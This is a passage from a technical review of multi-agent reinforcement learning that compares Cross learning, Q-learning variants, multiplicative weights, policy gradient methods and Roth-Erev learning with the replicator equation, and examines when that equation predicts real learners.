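When an action's probability is below α, the adjusted step α/xᵢ exceeds 1, and the estimate overshoots the reward it is moving towards. A practical version therefore multiplies the step size α by the smaller of β/xᵢ and 1, where β is a second small constant. *Mutation-bias learning* (Bauer, West and colleagues, 2026) uses the same cap in one of its rules. With α = 0.2 and β = 0.05, the capped rule reproduces the adjusted columns of the table. But the cap applies to an action with a probability of 1%, because that is below β. Its estimate moves by 0.2 of the gap at each play, or 0.002 per round on average, which is a fifth of the speed the equation requires.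 A smaller β extends the range of probabilities in which the equation holds, but slows all learning within that range, where the average speed is αβ.

Even below the cap, large steps make the estimates noisy. Suppose the rare action gives a reward of 1 or 0 with equal chance. With steps of 0.01 per play, its estimate eventually fluctuates with a standard deviation of about 0.035. With steps of 0.2, the standard deviation is about 0.17. At a temperature of 0.1, an error of 0.17 in one estimate can lower a 5% probability to about 1% or raise it to about 22%.

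Low temperatures make this worse, because softmax divides every error by τ. In simulations of Q-learners choosing from a continuous range of actions, Galstyan found that lower temperatures required smaller step sizes for the learners to behave as the equation predicted. An engineer who lowers the temperature to get closer to a Nash equilibrium must therefore also use smaller steps, which slows learning.

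Researchers disagree about how closely the adjusted rule follows the equation. Bloembergen and colleagues state that it follows the equation precisely, and Garrido-Merchán presents the equation as a theorem about frequency-adjusted learners. Bauer and colleagues object that Kaisers and Tuyls supported the link with an intuitive argument rather than a proof. The objection is a good one because the calculation above correctly gives the average change but nothing more. For Cross learning, Börgers and Sarin also had to show that the random deviations stay small over a whole path. Kianercy and Galstyan proved that learning converges in games where each player has two actions, but their proof is about the differential equation and leaves out the randomness of individual rewards.

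### Lenient learning

In the stag hunt, an agent often gets a low reward for hunting stag because its partner hasn't yet learned to do the same. A lenient Q-learning agent overlooks these early failures by collecting κ rewards for an action and updating its estimate with only the highest.

If the partner hunts stag with probability y, the best of κ attempts at stag pays 4 unless all of them fail, so it averages 4 − 3(1 − y)^κ. Stag therefore looks better than hare once y exceeds 0.42 with κ = 2 or 0.20 with κ = 5, compared with two thirds without leniency. At low temperatures, two agents that start with an even mix learn to hunt stag if κ is at least 2. The method relies on low rewards coming from a partner's mistakes. If they come from chance, a lenient agent will overvalue risky actions.

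*Empirical and Theoretical Support for Lenient Learning* (Bloembergen, Kaisers and Tuyls, 2011) compares lenient Q-learning with an evolutionary model of it, using pessimistic, neutral and optimistic initial estimates. The learners' paths differed considerably from the model and depended on the initial estimates, as expected when update speeds are unequal. With the frequency adjustment, the paths matched the model for all three kinds of initial estimates. In the stag hunt, the lenient version also reached the better equilibrium from a wider range of initial policies than the frequency-adjusted rule without leniency.

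### A rule with true mutation

Bauer, Alonso and colleagues (2024), in *Mutation-Bias Learning in Games*, instead started from the replicator-mutator equation and built a learning rule to match it. After each round, the agent makes its usual Cross learning update and then adds αM(cᵢ − xᵢ) to the probability of each action, where c is a fixed policy that gives every action a positive probability, such as uniform choice. On average, the probabilities change by α times the rate given by the replicator-mutator equation. The agent doesn't need to store estimates or divide by small probabilities.

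The rule is simple enough to prove a counterpart of the Cross learning theorem, with the replicator-mutator equation as the limit. Mutation also removes a weakness of Cross learning, which cannot settle at an equilibrium where agents randomise. The 2026 paper covers stable games, a class that includes zero-sum games. For any neighbourhood of the Nash equilibrium, however small, some choice of c, mutation strength and step size makes the learners return to that neighbourhood infinitely often with probability 1.

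Bauer and colleagues compared the mutation-bias rule with frequency-adjusted Q-learning at a temperature of 0.05. In matching pennies, both approached the equilibrium, but the mutation-bias learners needed about 500,000 rounds, roughly 1.45 times as many as the Q-learners. Both rules also worked in rock-paper-scissors with three actions. With five and nine actions, some Q-learning runs ended away from the equilibrium, while the mutation-bias learners still approached it, taking about 900,000 rounds with nine actions. This doesn't refute the Q-learning equation, because the temperature was low enough for noise to be a serious problem, and the researchers accept that other learning rates might restore convergence. However, the Q-learning rule lacks a proof that an engineer could use to determine whether such rates exist.

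Neither rule found the equilibrium in a three-player version of matching pennies, where both appeared to settle into a repeating cycle. The equation explains why mutation-bias learning failed, because the equilibrium is unstable when mutation is weak.

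## Policy gradients and multiplicative weights

Much of modern reinforcement learning uses policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy's parameters in the direction that raises expected reward. The theory of learning in games relies heavily on another rule, multiplicative weights. In the limit of small steps, multiplicative weights gives the replicator equation exactly, while the usual form of policy gradient does not.

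### Multiplicative weights

An agent that uses multiplicative weights, also called Hedge, keeps a weight for each action. After every round it multiplies the weight of action i by e^(αuᵢ), where uᵢ is the payoff that action i would have earned, then plays each action with a probability proportional to its weight. This update requires the agent to know what every action would have earned. If it sees only the reward for the action it played, it can divide that reward by the probability of playing that action, which gives an estimate that is correct on average but noisier.

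Multiplying weights amounts to applying softmax, at a temperature of 1, to running scores that add up the payoffs:

sᵢ ← sᵢ + αuᵢ

For small steps against an agent with policy y, the score of action i grows at the rate (Ay)ᵢ. Taking logarithms and differentiating, as for Q-learning, gives

(1/xᵢ) dxᵢ/dt = dsᵢ/dt − Σₖ xₖ dsₖ/dt = (Ay)ᵢ − x·Ay

This is the replicator equation. There is no exploration term because the scores never fade.

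Another version of the rule multiplies each weight by 1 + αuᵢ. *Making the most of potential* points out that as α grows without bound, this version approaches xᵢ ← xᵢuᵢ/(x·u), the replicator equation for populations with separate generations. The exponential version does not approach this equation as α grows, and it can become chaotic when the steps are large.

### Regret and regularised learning

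An agent's regret is the total payoff of the best fixed action, chosen in hindsight, minus what the agent earned. A no-regret rule is one whose regret per round tends to zero however the payoffs change. The replicator equation has this property in continuous time, and the proof is short. Let p be any fixed policy, and measure its distance from the agent's policy by the Kullback-Leibler divergence D(p‖x) = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/xᵢ), which is zero only when the two are equal. Under the replicator equation with payoffs u,

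dD(p‖x)/dt = −(p·u − x·u)

The bracket is the difference between p's payoff and the agent's at that moment. Its integral from time 0 to time T is the agent's total shortfall, D(p‖x(0)) − D(p‖x(T)), which is at most D(p‖x(0)). If the agent starts with a uniform policy over n actions, its regret therefore never exceeds ln n, or about 0.69 with two actions.

Learners that take finite steps incur more regret. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) gives a bound on this regret. For a single decision with n actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, the bound comes to √(2T ln n) after T rounds if the agent sets its step size to √(2 ln n / T). With two actions and 10,000 rounds, the regret is at most 118, or about 0.012 per round. If both agents in a zero-sum game use no-regret rules, their average policies approach a Nash equilibrium, even if the policies themselves keep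 circling.

Multiplicative weights belongs to a family of rules called "follow the regularised leader". Each round, the agent chooses the policy x that maximises x·s − h(x), where h is a convex penalty that keeps it from committing too early. If h is the negative entropy Σᵢ xᵢ ln xᵢ, the solution is softmax and the limit is the replicator equation; other penalties lead to other equations.

### Softmax policy gradient

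In its simplest form, softmax policy gradient also keeps one score per action and applies softmax, but it moves the scores up the gradient of expected reward, x·Ay. That gradient is

dsᵢ/dt = xᵢ [ (Ay)ᵢ − x·Ay ]

The right side is the replicator equation's, but here it gives the rate of change of a score, where the replicator equation gives that of a probability. Softmax then brings in the probabilities a second time. Writing gᵢ for the advantage (Ay)ᵢ − x·Ay,

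dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ [ xᵢgᵢ − Σₖ xₖ²gₖ ]

REINFORCE, the standard sampled version of policy gradient, changes an agent's scores by the same amounts as Cross learning would change its probabilities.

With two actions whose payoffs differ by Δ, the equation becomes

dx/dt = 2x²(1 − x)²Δ

*The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) derives the same form for agents playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The replicator equation gives x(1 − x)Δ, so softmax policy gradient runs at 2x(1 − x) times the replicator speed, which is half the speed at x = 0.5 and about one-fiftieth at x = 0.01. A larger step size can't correct this, because the factor changes as the agent learns.

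### Natural policy gradient

Ordinary gradient ascent measures the length of a step by how much the scores change. But the same change in a score can change the policy by very different amounts. With two actions, raising one score by 0.1 adds about 0.025 to a probability of 0.5 but only 0.001 to a probability of 0.01. Natural policy gradient uses Fisher information to measure how far the policy itself moves. The squared length of a small change dx is then Σᵢ (dxᵢ)²/xᵢ, so going from 0.01 to 0.02 counts as about five times as far as going from 0.50 to 0.51.

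The effect on the equation is easiest to see with the Fisher information matrix F, which has xᵢ(1 − xᵢ) on the diagonal and −xᵢxⱼ elsewhere. Multiplying any list of payoffs u by F gives xᵢ(uᵢ − x·u), so the replicator equation is dx/dt = Fu. The same matrix converts changes in scores into changes in probabilities. The two methods compare as follows:

| | Change in scores | Change in policy |
|---|---|---|
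| **Softmax policy gradient** | Fu | FFu |
| **Natural policy gradient** | u | Fu |

Natural policy gradient multiplies the gradient by the inverse of F, which cancels one of the two factors and leaves the replicator equation. Strictly, F has no inverse, because adding the same number to every score leaves the policy unchanged. The update to the scores is therefore determined only up to such a constant, but the change in the policy is still fully determined.

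Biologists arrived at this measure of distance independently. Frank (2009) shows in *Natural Selection Maximizes Fisher Information* that Fisher information is the intrinsic metric of natural selection.

### Projected gradient ascent

An agent can also apply gradient ascent directly to its action probabilities, without softmax, projecting the result back whenever a probability would leave the range from 0 to 1. Kaisers and colleagues compared such methods with reinforcement learners in 2012 and found that both use the gradient of expected reward but weight it differently. For two actions, projected gradient ascent gives dx/dt = Δ/2, which does not depend on x until x reaches 0 or 1. The table uses Δ = 1.

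| Probability of the better action | Projected gradient | Replicator equation | Softmax policy gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.016 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.0099 | 0.0002 |
| **Time to rise from 0.01 to 0.5** | 0.98 | 4.6 | 54 |

Projected gradient ascent can reduce an action's probability to zero in finite time and later raise it again, neither of which the replicator equation allows. While every action has positive probability, projected gradient ascent is the same as "follow the regularised leader" with the penalty h(x) = ½Σᵢ xᵢ².

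### Neural Replicator Dynamics

In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network with weights θ produces the scores. A full natural gradient then requires the Fisher matrix for all the weights, which is expensive to invert. Neural Replicator Dynamics (NeuRD), which Hennes and colleagues developed mainly at DeepMind, avoids this by changing one line of the policy gradient algorithm:

Policy gradient: θ ← θ + α Σᵢ gᵢ ∇xᵢ

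NeuRD: θ ← θ + α Σᵢ gᵢ ∇sᵢ

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to the network's weights. Policy gradient differentiates the probabilities, whereas NeuRD differentiates the scores and so skips the softmax. Hennes and colleagues proved that NeuRD's update uses a natural gradient at the softmax layer and an ordinary gradient in the rest of the network. When each action has its own score and there is no network, NeuRD is identical to multiplicative weights.

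Their motivating test was a game of matching pennies in which the opponent shows heads for the first 40% of rounds and tails for the rest. The learner wins by matching, and it sees what every action would have earned. The regret of multiplicative weights stayed nearly constant as the game got longer, while the regret of softmax policy gradient grew roughly as the square root of the number of rounds, even with the step size tuned for each length. When the researchers added a third action that always forfeits the round, the regret of policy gradient grew in proportion to the number of rounds. By the time the opponent switches, the policy gradient learner gives tails a tiny probability, so the score for tails hardly rises. The score for heads hardly falls either, because a policy that nearly always plays heads has an average payoff close to that of heads.

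Low regret is a weak standard here. Multiplicative weights needs about another 40% of the rounds to undo what it learned in the first 40%, and it loses most of those rounds. It averages about 0.2 per round, the same as an agent that always plays tails, while an agent that switched immediately would earn nearly 1. In NeuRD, the gaps between scores can also grow without limit, so Hennes and colleagues suggest blocking updates that would push a score past a threshold.

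They then tested NeuRD in three small games with hidden information: Kuhn poker, Leduc poker and a five-card version of the bidding game Goofspiel. These have 12, 936 and 2,124 distinct decision situations respectively. The main measure was NashConv, the sum of what each player could gain by switching to a best response, which is zero at a Nash equilibrium. In Leduc poker without neural networks, NeuRD's average policy approached equilibrium faster and more closely than policy gradient's. In the tests with networks, they reversed the sign of all rewards every 330,000 iterations without resetting the policies. Over 40 random initialisations, NeuRD converged faster in all three games, reached a lower final NashConv and depended less on the strength of entropy regularisation.

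These experiments are good evidence that the extra factor matters in practice, since the algorithms differ in little else. They are weaker evidence for the guarantees, because the proof of convergence covers average policies without function approximation, while the network experiments evaluated the current policy and used entropy regularisation to make it converge. The experiments compared NeuRD only with plain softmax policy gradient, so they don't show how it compares with other methods for such games.

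### Bernasconi's theorem

*The evolutionary dynamics of soft-max policy gradient in multi-agent settings* (Bernasconi, Cacciamani and colleagues, 2025) later proved that unmodified softmax policy gradient in one game is equivalent to the replicator equation in another game, whose payoffs are a non-convex transformation of the original payoffs. In the notation above, the transformed payoff of action i is xᵢgᵢ. This payoff depends on the agent's own policy, so no payoff matrix can reproduce it, and standard results about the replicator equation in matrix games don't carry over automatically.

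An earlier workshop version, *On the Evolutionary Dynamics of Soft-Max Policy Gradient in Multi-Agent Games* (2022), sets out the theorems in detail. One covers symmetric games with a single population. If an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) in such a game gives every action a positive probability, it is asymptotically stable under softmax policy gradient, as it is under the replicator equation.

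Although they differ in speed, the two equations have the same rest points wherever all actions are in use, because Fu and FFu are zero for the same policies. For a small departure z from the ESS, the replicator equation gives dz/dt = FAz and softmax policy gradient gives dz/dt = FFAz. The weighted squared distance, z·F⁻¹z for the replicator equation and z·F⁻²z for softmax policy gradient, then changes at the rate 2z·Az, which is negative for every departure from an ESS of this kind. Both equations therefore lead back to the ESS, by different paths and at different speeds. In the hawk-dove game, where the ESS is an even mix, the distance halves every 1.4 units of time under the replicator equation and every 2.8 under softmax policy gradient.

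The theorem doesn't cover an ESS that excludes some actions, such as defection in the prisoner's dilemma. With two actions, the equation shows that softmax policy gradient still converges to such an ESS, but slowly. Against a fixed opponent, its shortfall from the best response shrinks in proportion to 1/t, whereas under the replicator equation it shrinks exponentially. If the payoffs differ by 1, an agent that starts with an even mix takes 54 units of time to reach a 99% probability of playing the better action and 506 to reach 99.9%. Under the replicator equation, it takes 4.6 and 6.9.

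With three or more actions, the direction of learning can differ too. Suppose the expected payoffs are 1, 0.8 and 0, and the agent plays the actions with probabilities 0.05, 0.6 and 0.35. Under the replicator equation, the probability of the best action rises at a rate of 0.0235. Under softmax policy gradient, it initially falls at a rate of 0.0005, because the agent plays the second-best action so often that its score grows about seven times as fast as the best action's. Bernasconi and colleagues mapped the region of "bad initialisations", where the probability of some inferior action rises relative to that of the best one. Such a region exists in every game with more than two actions and a unique best response, but it never contains the uniform policy. In zero-sum games whose only equilibrium uses every action, an opponent who knows the agent's policy can use linear programming to find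 a fixed strategy that puts any starting point except the uniform policy in this region.

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) prove a related result in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, a study motivated by language-model training. When two actions are equally good, softmax policy gradient favours the one that is more probable at the start. For example, with payoffs of 1, 1 and 0 and initial probabilities of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6, the replicator equation keeps the two good actions at a ratio of 3 to 1. Under softmax policy gradient, the ratio reaches about 21 to 1 by the time the bad action's probability has fallen to 1.3%, and it continues to grow.

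When two agents learn separately, the stability result no longer helps. Bernasconi and colleagues show that softmax policy gradient then can't converge to an equilibrium in which both agents give every action a positive probability, a limitation it shares with the replicator equation. In their simulations of rock-paper-scissors, policies that started close together spread across the whole range within 10,000 rounds. The researchers interpret this as chaos, but neighbouring cycles that take different times to complete would also spread the policies out, so the experiment alone doesn't establish the exponential separation that chaos requires.

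### Natural selection as a learning algorithm

The regret bound for the replicator equation applies to populations as well as to agents. The types become the actions, and their growth rates become the payoffs. Regret is then the logarithm of the ratio of the size a lineage with some fixed composition would have reached to the size of the evolving lineage. Suppose the best type makes up 1% of a population at the start and eventually takes over. The bound is ln 100, or 4.6, so the lineage ends up at least a hundredth of the size it would have had if every founder had been of the best type.

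*The efficiency of information gain by natural selection* (McGee, Kosterlitz and colleagues, 2026) uses regret to revise a 1961 result by the geneticist Motoo Kimura, who showed that the information a population gains through selection is proportional to the growth it loses because selection is gradual. McGee and colleagues found that Kimura's model was inconsistent with selection experiments on the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. When conditions vary, no fixed composition is ideal in all of them, so some loss of growth is not due to slow learning. Regret excludes this loss by comparing the population with a fixed composition in the same sequence of environments. McGee and colleagues prove that information gain cannot exceed regret, even when fitness depends on the population's composition. In the continuous-time calculation above, the two are equal if information gain means the fall in D(p‖x).

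*Natural selection as the process of accumulating adaptive information* (McGee, 2021), which presents an earlier version of the theory, shows how much regret depends on the environment. If the population is converging to a fixed evolutionarily stable state p, total regret is at most D(p‖x(0)), and regret per generation tends to zero. This holds even in the prisoner's dilemma, where selection lowers average fitness as defectors spread. Regret there is measured against a small group that defected from the beginning among the same neighbours, and the evolving population does almost as well as that group. Low regret therefore doesn't indicate whether the joint outcome is good, for populations or for learning agents.

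If the environment can change in any way, the dissertation's bound is looser:

regret ≤ [ L + e·D(p‖x(0)) ] / (e − 1)

Here p is the best fixed composition in hindsight, L is the growth that p loses relative to the best type in each condition, and e is about 2.718. Regret can keep rising because L can. An agent using multiplicative weights can avoid this by choosing smaller steps for longer games, but selection has a fixed step size. Selection still has a better worst case than a rule that puts all its weight on whichever type has done best so far. That rule learns faster in a constant environment, but it can lose heavily if the environment repeatedly changes so that the current leader does badly.

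These results treat the population as one learner, whereas Chastain and colleagues proposed in 2014 that sexual reproduction makes each gene a separate learner, with the gene's variants as its actions. *On Sex, Evolution, and the Multiplicative Weights Update Algorithm* (Meir and Parkes, 2015) summarises the theory as genes following multiplicative weights in a coordination game. The result holds only if selection is weak and the variants of different genes remain statistically independent across the population.

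## When the equation predicts real learners and when it fails

The replicator equation describes a learner's average motion. An actual learner stays close to that average only if its steps are small, the period of interest is finite, chance averages out, all parts of the policies adjust at comparable speeds, and the learner stores each probability separately. Each of these conditions fails in some simple case.

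### The five conditions

Chasparis (2017), in *Stochastic Stability Analysis of Perturbed Learning Automata with Constant Step-Size*, points out that Cross's original rule had a step size of 1. Suppose two agents play a prisoner's dilemma and start out equally likely to cooperate or defect. Each gets 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the cooperator gets 0. At a step size of 1, one round of mutual cooperation raises each agent's probability of cooperating from 0.5 to 0.8, and a second raises it to 0.92. Under the equation, the agents never cooperate in every round, but the chance that they do is about 12% at a step size of 1 and about 3 in a billion at a step size of 0.1.

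The Cross learning theorem covers only finite times, and no single step size is small enough for all of them. In matching pennies, Cross learners eventually leave the predicted path and never return to it. Norman (2023), in *Pigouvian Algorithmic Platform Design*, applies the theorem to pricing algorithms and treats it as a guide to how much training the approximation requires.

Chance can matter even over short periods. Suppose two learners with identical policies play the hawk-dove game. The equation predicts that they will stay identical and both end up at an even mix of hawk and dove. But once chance makes one learner slightly more hawkish, the other does better by playing dove, and the difference grows. In the simulations in *Fixation and escape times in stochastic game learning* (Realpe-Gomez, Szczesny and colleagues, 2011), one learner ended up always playing hawk and the other always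 dove.

Ordinary Q-learning leaves its predicted path because of unequal update speeds, and differences between agents can also change the outcome. In the stag hunt, suppose one agent starts by hunting stag 80% of the time and its partner 50%. If both have the same step size, the equation predicts that both will end up hunting hare. If the partner's steps are twice as large, the partner passes the two-thirds threshold before the other agent falls below it, and both end up hunting stag.

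The last condition fails when experience in one situation changes the agent's behaviour in another. Suppose an agent meets two situations equally often and has two actions. The first action gives a reward of 1 in one situation and 0 in the other, while the second gives 0 and 0.6. The agent learns the better action in each situation if it has a separate policy for each, but with one shared policy it learns the first action everywhere, because that action's average reward is 0.5 and the second's is 0.3. Neural networks share weights between situations, so learning in one can similarly change behaviour in others.

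### Constant and shrinking steps

Stochastic approximation is the branch of probability theory that compares random step-by-step processes with differential equations. It writes the learning rule as

xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + γₙ [ f(xₙ) + noise ]

Here γₙ is the step size in round n, f is the right-hand side of the differential equation, and the noise has mean zero given the earlier rounds. The time elapsed in the differential equation is the sum of the step sizes so far.

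With a constant step size α, the random deviations accumulated by time t have a typical size proportional to √(αt). How soon these deviations spoil the prediction depends on the equation. Near an unstable rest point, the equation amplifies every error exponentially, so the prediction lasts only for a time proportional to ln(1/α). Where paths form closed loops, the equation neither amplifies nor corrects errors, and the prediction lasts for a time proportional to 1/α. An attracting rest point inside the range of policies pulls the learners back. They then fluctuate around it at a distance of about √α, and the time before chance carries them away grows exponentially with 1/α. Ianni's *Learning Strict Nash Equilibrium Through Reinforcement* proves for a related learning rule that the error can stay small over any length of time near a strict Nash equilibrium.

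Shrinking steps allow stronger conclusions about the long run. The usual conditions are that the sum of the γₙ is infinite, so the learner can still travel any distance, and that the sum of their squares is finite, so the total variance of the remaining noise tends to zero. Over any fixed stretch of time, the learner therefore follows the equation more and more closely, and its long-run behaviour must be one the equation allows.

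Such a guarantee can take a very large number of rounds to have any effect. With γₙ = 1/n, the equation's elapsed time grows only as the logarithm of the number of rounds. A learner that has completed 1,000 rounds needs about 22 million more to advance by ten units of that time.

### Lock-in in matching pennies

Under the replicator equation, the strategies of two agents playing matching pennies circle forever around the even mix, where each agent plays both actions with equal probability. If every reward is positive, for example 0.8 for the winner and 0.2 for the loser, Cross learners with a fixed step size instead end up repeating one pair of actions forever.

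Suppose that the agents keep repeating one pair of actions, and that the loser's probability of its other action is δ. Even a losing round strengthens the action that the loser played, so after k rounds this probability is δ(1 − 0.2α)ᵏ. Adding it up over all future rounds gives the expected number of times the loser would try the other action:

δ + δ(1 − 0.2α) + δ(1 − 0.2α)² + … = δ/(0.2α)

With a step size of 0.01 and δ = 0.0002, the sum is 0.1. The loser will probably never try its other action again or discover that it now yields 0.8. The winner's probability of trying its other action falls even faster.

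At any moment, each agent has an action with a probability of at least one half. The chance that both agents play these actions in every later round is at least some positive number, which depends on the step size but not on their current policies. Because this bound always holds, the agents eventually lock in with probability 1. The final pair of actions is never a Nash equilibrium, because matching pennies has no equilibrium in pure actions.

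Hopkins and Posch (2003), in *Attainability of Boundary Points under Reinforcement Learning*, describe Börgers and Sarin's result more cautiously, as showing that learners whose steps never shrink can end up repeating actions that do not form an equilibrium. Similarly, according to *Solving Two Person Zero Sum Stochastic Games With Incomplete Information* (2021), most learning automata used in games settle on a single action and so cannot learn an equilibrium in which agents randomise. The same paper adds that earlier algorithms, including those in *Decentralized learning of Nash equilibria in multi-person stochastic games with incomplete information* (Sastry, Phansalkar and Thathachar, 1994), focused on games with an equilibrium in pure actions.

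Exact lock-in requires rewards to be positive. If the loser receives exactly 0, its policy doesn't change after a loss, so it eventually tries its other action and wins. But while the loser waits, the winner's probability of switching keeps shrinking, which makes the next wait far longer. In a computer simulation, this probability soon rounds to zero, and the result looks like lock-in.

Chance moves the learners to the edge slowly. With rewards of 0.8 and 0.2 and a step size of α, the squared distance from the even mix grows by about 0.17α² per round near the centre. By this rough calculation, the learners reach the edge after about 15,000 rounds, or seven loops, at a step size of 0.01, and after about 1.5 million rounds, or 70 loops, at 0.001. A simulation of a few loops can therefore agree well with the equation, even though the same learners would lock in if the run continued.

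Other learning rules avoid the problem. *Solving Two Person Zero Sum Stochastic Games With Incomplete Information* proposes artificial barriers that keep the automaton from settling on one action, and proves that its scheme can reach a mixed equilibrium. Bauer and colleagues observe that Cross learning also leaves the replicator path quickly in rock-paper-scissors, and they use mutation to keep agents from settling on one action. In fictitious play, agents respond to the frequencies of each other's past actions. *Towards a taxonomy* confirms that this rule converges to the even mix in matching pennies.

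### Roth-Erev learning

Alvin Roth and Ido Erev developed a learning model to explain how people behave in laboratory games. For each action, the agent keeps a running total qᵢ of the rewards it has earned from that action, starting from a positive value. It then plays action i with probability xᵢ = qᵢ/Q, where Q is the sum of the totals. After the agent plays action j and receives r,

xⱼ ← xⱼ + [ r/(Q + r) ] (1 − xⱼ)

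This is a Cross update with step size 1/(Q + r). Since Q grows with every reward, the step shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n. The economist W. Brian Arthur proposed a variant in 1993 that rescales the totals so the step is about 1/(nC), where C is a constant.

The sum used above for matching pennies determines whether these learners can get stuck. Suppose an agent keeps playing an action with payoff u and neglects another.

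| Learning rule | Probability of the neglected action after n rounds | Expected number of further tries |
|---|---|---|
| Cross learning, fixed step α | Proportional to (1 − αu)ⁿ | Finite |
| Arthur's rule | Roughly proportional to n^(−u/C) | Finite if u is greater than C |
| Roth-Erev learning | Roughly proportional to 1/n | Infinite |

Hopkins and Posch illustrate the difference with a game in which one action gives a payoff of 2 and the other gives 1, whatever the other agent does. If C is below 1, two agents using Arthur's rule have a positive chance of converging to an outcome in which at least one plays the inferior action, even though that outcome is unstable under the replicator equation. If C exceeds every payoff, the agents cannot converge to an unstable outcome in any game with two actions per agent. The differential equation has the same rest points with the same stability in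 both cases, so it cannot distinguish them.

Hopkins and Posch prove that Roth-Erev learning has probability zero of converging to a rest point that is not a Nash equilibrium. In two-player games, the same holds for Nash equilibria that are linearly unstable under the replicator equation, meaning that small departures from them grow exponentially. Earlier papers had made similar claims, but some relied on a theorem that requires noise in every direction, and there is no noise at a corner, where each agent plays only one action. Hopkins and Posch conclude that the claims were essentially correct despite their incorrect proofs. They also show that Roth-Erev learners converge with probability 1 to a pure Nash equilibrium in a class of games that includes the stag hunt.

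Matching pennies needs a separate argument. A Roth-Erev agent that has earned more takes smaller steps, so its limiting equation is the replicator equation multiplied by a speed that depends on its past rewards. As each speed settles, it approaches 1 divided by the agent's expected reward. Replacing it with this value gives Maynard Smith's version of the replicator equation. If the two agents' expected rewards are u and v, then under this version

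d/dt ln[ x(1 − x)y(1 − y) ] = (u − v)²/(uv)

The product x(1 − x)y(1 − y) is largest at the even mix, and the right side is never negative, so the paths spiral inwards. Beggs (2005) proves in *On the Convergence of Reinforcement Learning* that the actual learners also converge in any constant-sum game with two actions per agent and a unique equilibrium. For a related rule, Posch (1994) guarantees convergence to a pure pair in *Cycling with a Generalized Urn Scheme and a Learning Algorithm* only if the game has a strict Nash equilibrium, and the rule can cycle if it has none.

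Beggs's theorem has little practical value in matching pennies because the steps shrink so fast. With rewards of 0.8 and 0.2, one loop near the centre takes about 10.5 units of time, during which the number of rounds grows about 35,000-fold. Learners that finish one loop at round 1,000 finish the next at about round 35 million.

### Large batches instead of small steps

An agent can also reduce noise by keeping its policy fixed for a batch of N rounds and then making one update from the average. As N grows, chance disappears from each update, whatever the step size. For Cross learning the limit is

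xᵢ ← xᵢ + αxᵢ [ (Ay)ᵢ − x·Ay ]

A learner that updates with step size α after each batch of N rounds moves in jumps, so it follows a difference equation rather than a differential equation. Over a given stretch of the differential equation's time, the variance from noise is proportional to α/N, and the number of rounds is proportional to N/α. Making the batch ten times as large therefore reduces noise as much as cutting the step to a tenth, and takes the same number of rounds. But if the step stays large, the jumps can depart from the differential equation even without noise, and in matching pennies they spiral outwards.

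A large batch also helps little near an unstable rest point. In their hawk-dove simulations, Realpe-Gomez and colleagues found that the time until the agents settled on opposite actions grew only as the logarithm of the batch size N. The difference between the two policies starts out proportional to 1/√N and grows exponentially, so at their parameter values, a batch ten times as large delays the split by only about 460 updates.

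Barfuss (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in the Infinite Memory Limit*, tested a batch version of Q-learning in a single-agent problem and in a two-agent version of matching pennies with changing situations. The learner made 100 updates with batches of 50, 500 or 5,000 rounds. Its paths came closer to those predicted by the deterministic equation as the batches grew, but learning with the largest batches took 505,000 rounds.

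A second algorithm used experience replay, learning again from stored past rounds, and needed only 5,100. It matched the equation well in the single-agent problem but not in matching pennies. Barfuss says this is because each agent's memory leaves out what the other agent did. Old rewards came from play against an opponent that has since changed, so averaging more of them does not show what an action would earn now. The comparison rests on plots of a few paths in two small problems, but the difficulty applies to any independent learner that reuses old data.

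### Outcomes that depend on noise

Even very rare experiments can decide where learners spend most of their time. An outcome is stochastically stable if agents still spend a positive share of their time there in the long run as the rate of experiments tends to zero. Chasparis analysed Cross learners that have a small constant step size and choose at random with a small probability. He proved that in every game with positive rewards, only pure combinations of actions are stochastically stable. This holds even in matching pennies, where no pure combination is an equilibrium. The theorem does not establish which combinations the agents favour in a given game.

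Noise can also change the outcome of the prisoner's dilemma. Under the Q-learning equation, the learning rate affects only how fast agents learn, and at low temperatures they end up close to mutual defection. In *Reinforcement learning in a prisoner's dilemma*, Dolgopolov (2024) studied agents, including simple Q-learners, that gradually stop experimenting after exploring their options. Whether these agents end up cooperating or defecting depends on a formula relating the learning rate to the payoffs.

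The payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1 show why the learning rate can matter. Suppose two Q-learners defect except when experimenting, and value defection at 1 and cooperation at 0. If both happen to cooperate in the same round, each receives 3 and raises its estimate for cooperation to 3α. With a learning rate above one third, this exceeds 1, so both now prefer to cooperate. With a learning rate of 0.1, they need four rounds of joint cooperation before experiments by one agent alone bring the estimates back down. As experiments become rarer, four of these rounds become far less likely than one. An equation for the average motion leaves out these events because they are rare.

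*Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation* reports that when agents in the repeated prisoner's dilemma remember the previous round, random fluctuations in learning doubled the final rate of cooperation, to as much as 80%. In *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Schäfer (2022) added noise to the replicator equation and could then predict from the payoffs when simulated Q-learners would cooperate. This suggests that researchers can sometimes keep using the equation if they also model the noise.

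*Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) connects the question to pricing algorithms, citing evidence that in Germany's retail petrol market such software raised profit margins only when several competitors adopted it. Noise does not always lead learners to the better joint outcome. Garrido-Merchán lists cases in which noisy independent learners select the safer equilibrium over the one that gives everyone a higher payoff. In the stag hunt, the safer equilibrium is hunting hare.

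### Learning rules and their equations

In the table, "exact" refers to the average change in one round, and "limit" refers to whole paths over a finite time as steps shrink, unless the entry gives another condition. The second row includes the probability-matching effect that Börgers and Sarin found.

| Learning rule | Equation | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Cross learning | Replicator equation | Exact on average; limit for the path |
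| Cross learning with an aspiration level | Replicator equation plus a push towards equal probabilities | Exact on average; limit for the path |
| Mutation-bias learning | Replicator-mutator equation | Exact on average; limit for the path |
| Multiplicative weights | Replicator equation | Limit |
| Natural policy gradient, with one score per action | Replicator equation | Limit |
| Softmax policy gradient, with one score per action | Replicator equation with payoffs that depend on the agent's own policy | Limit |
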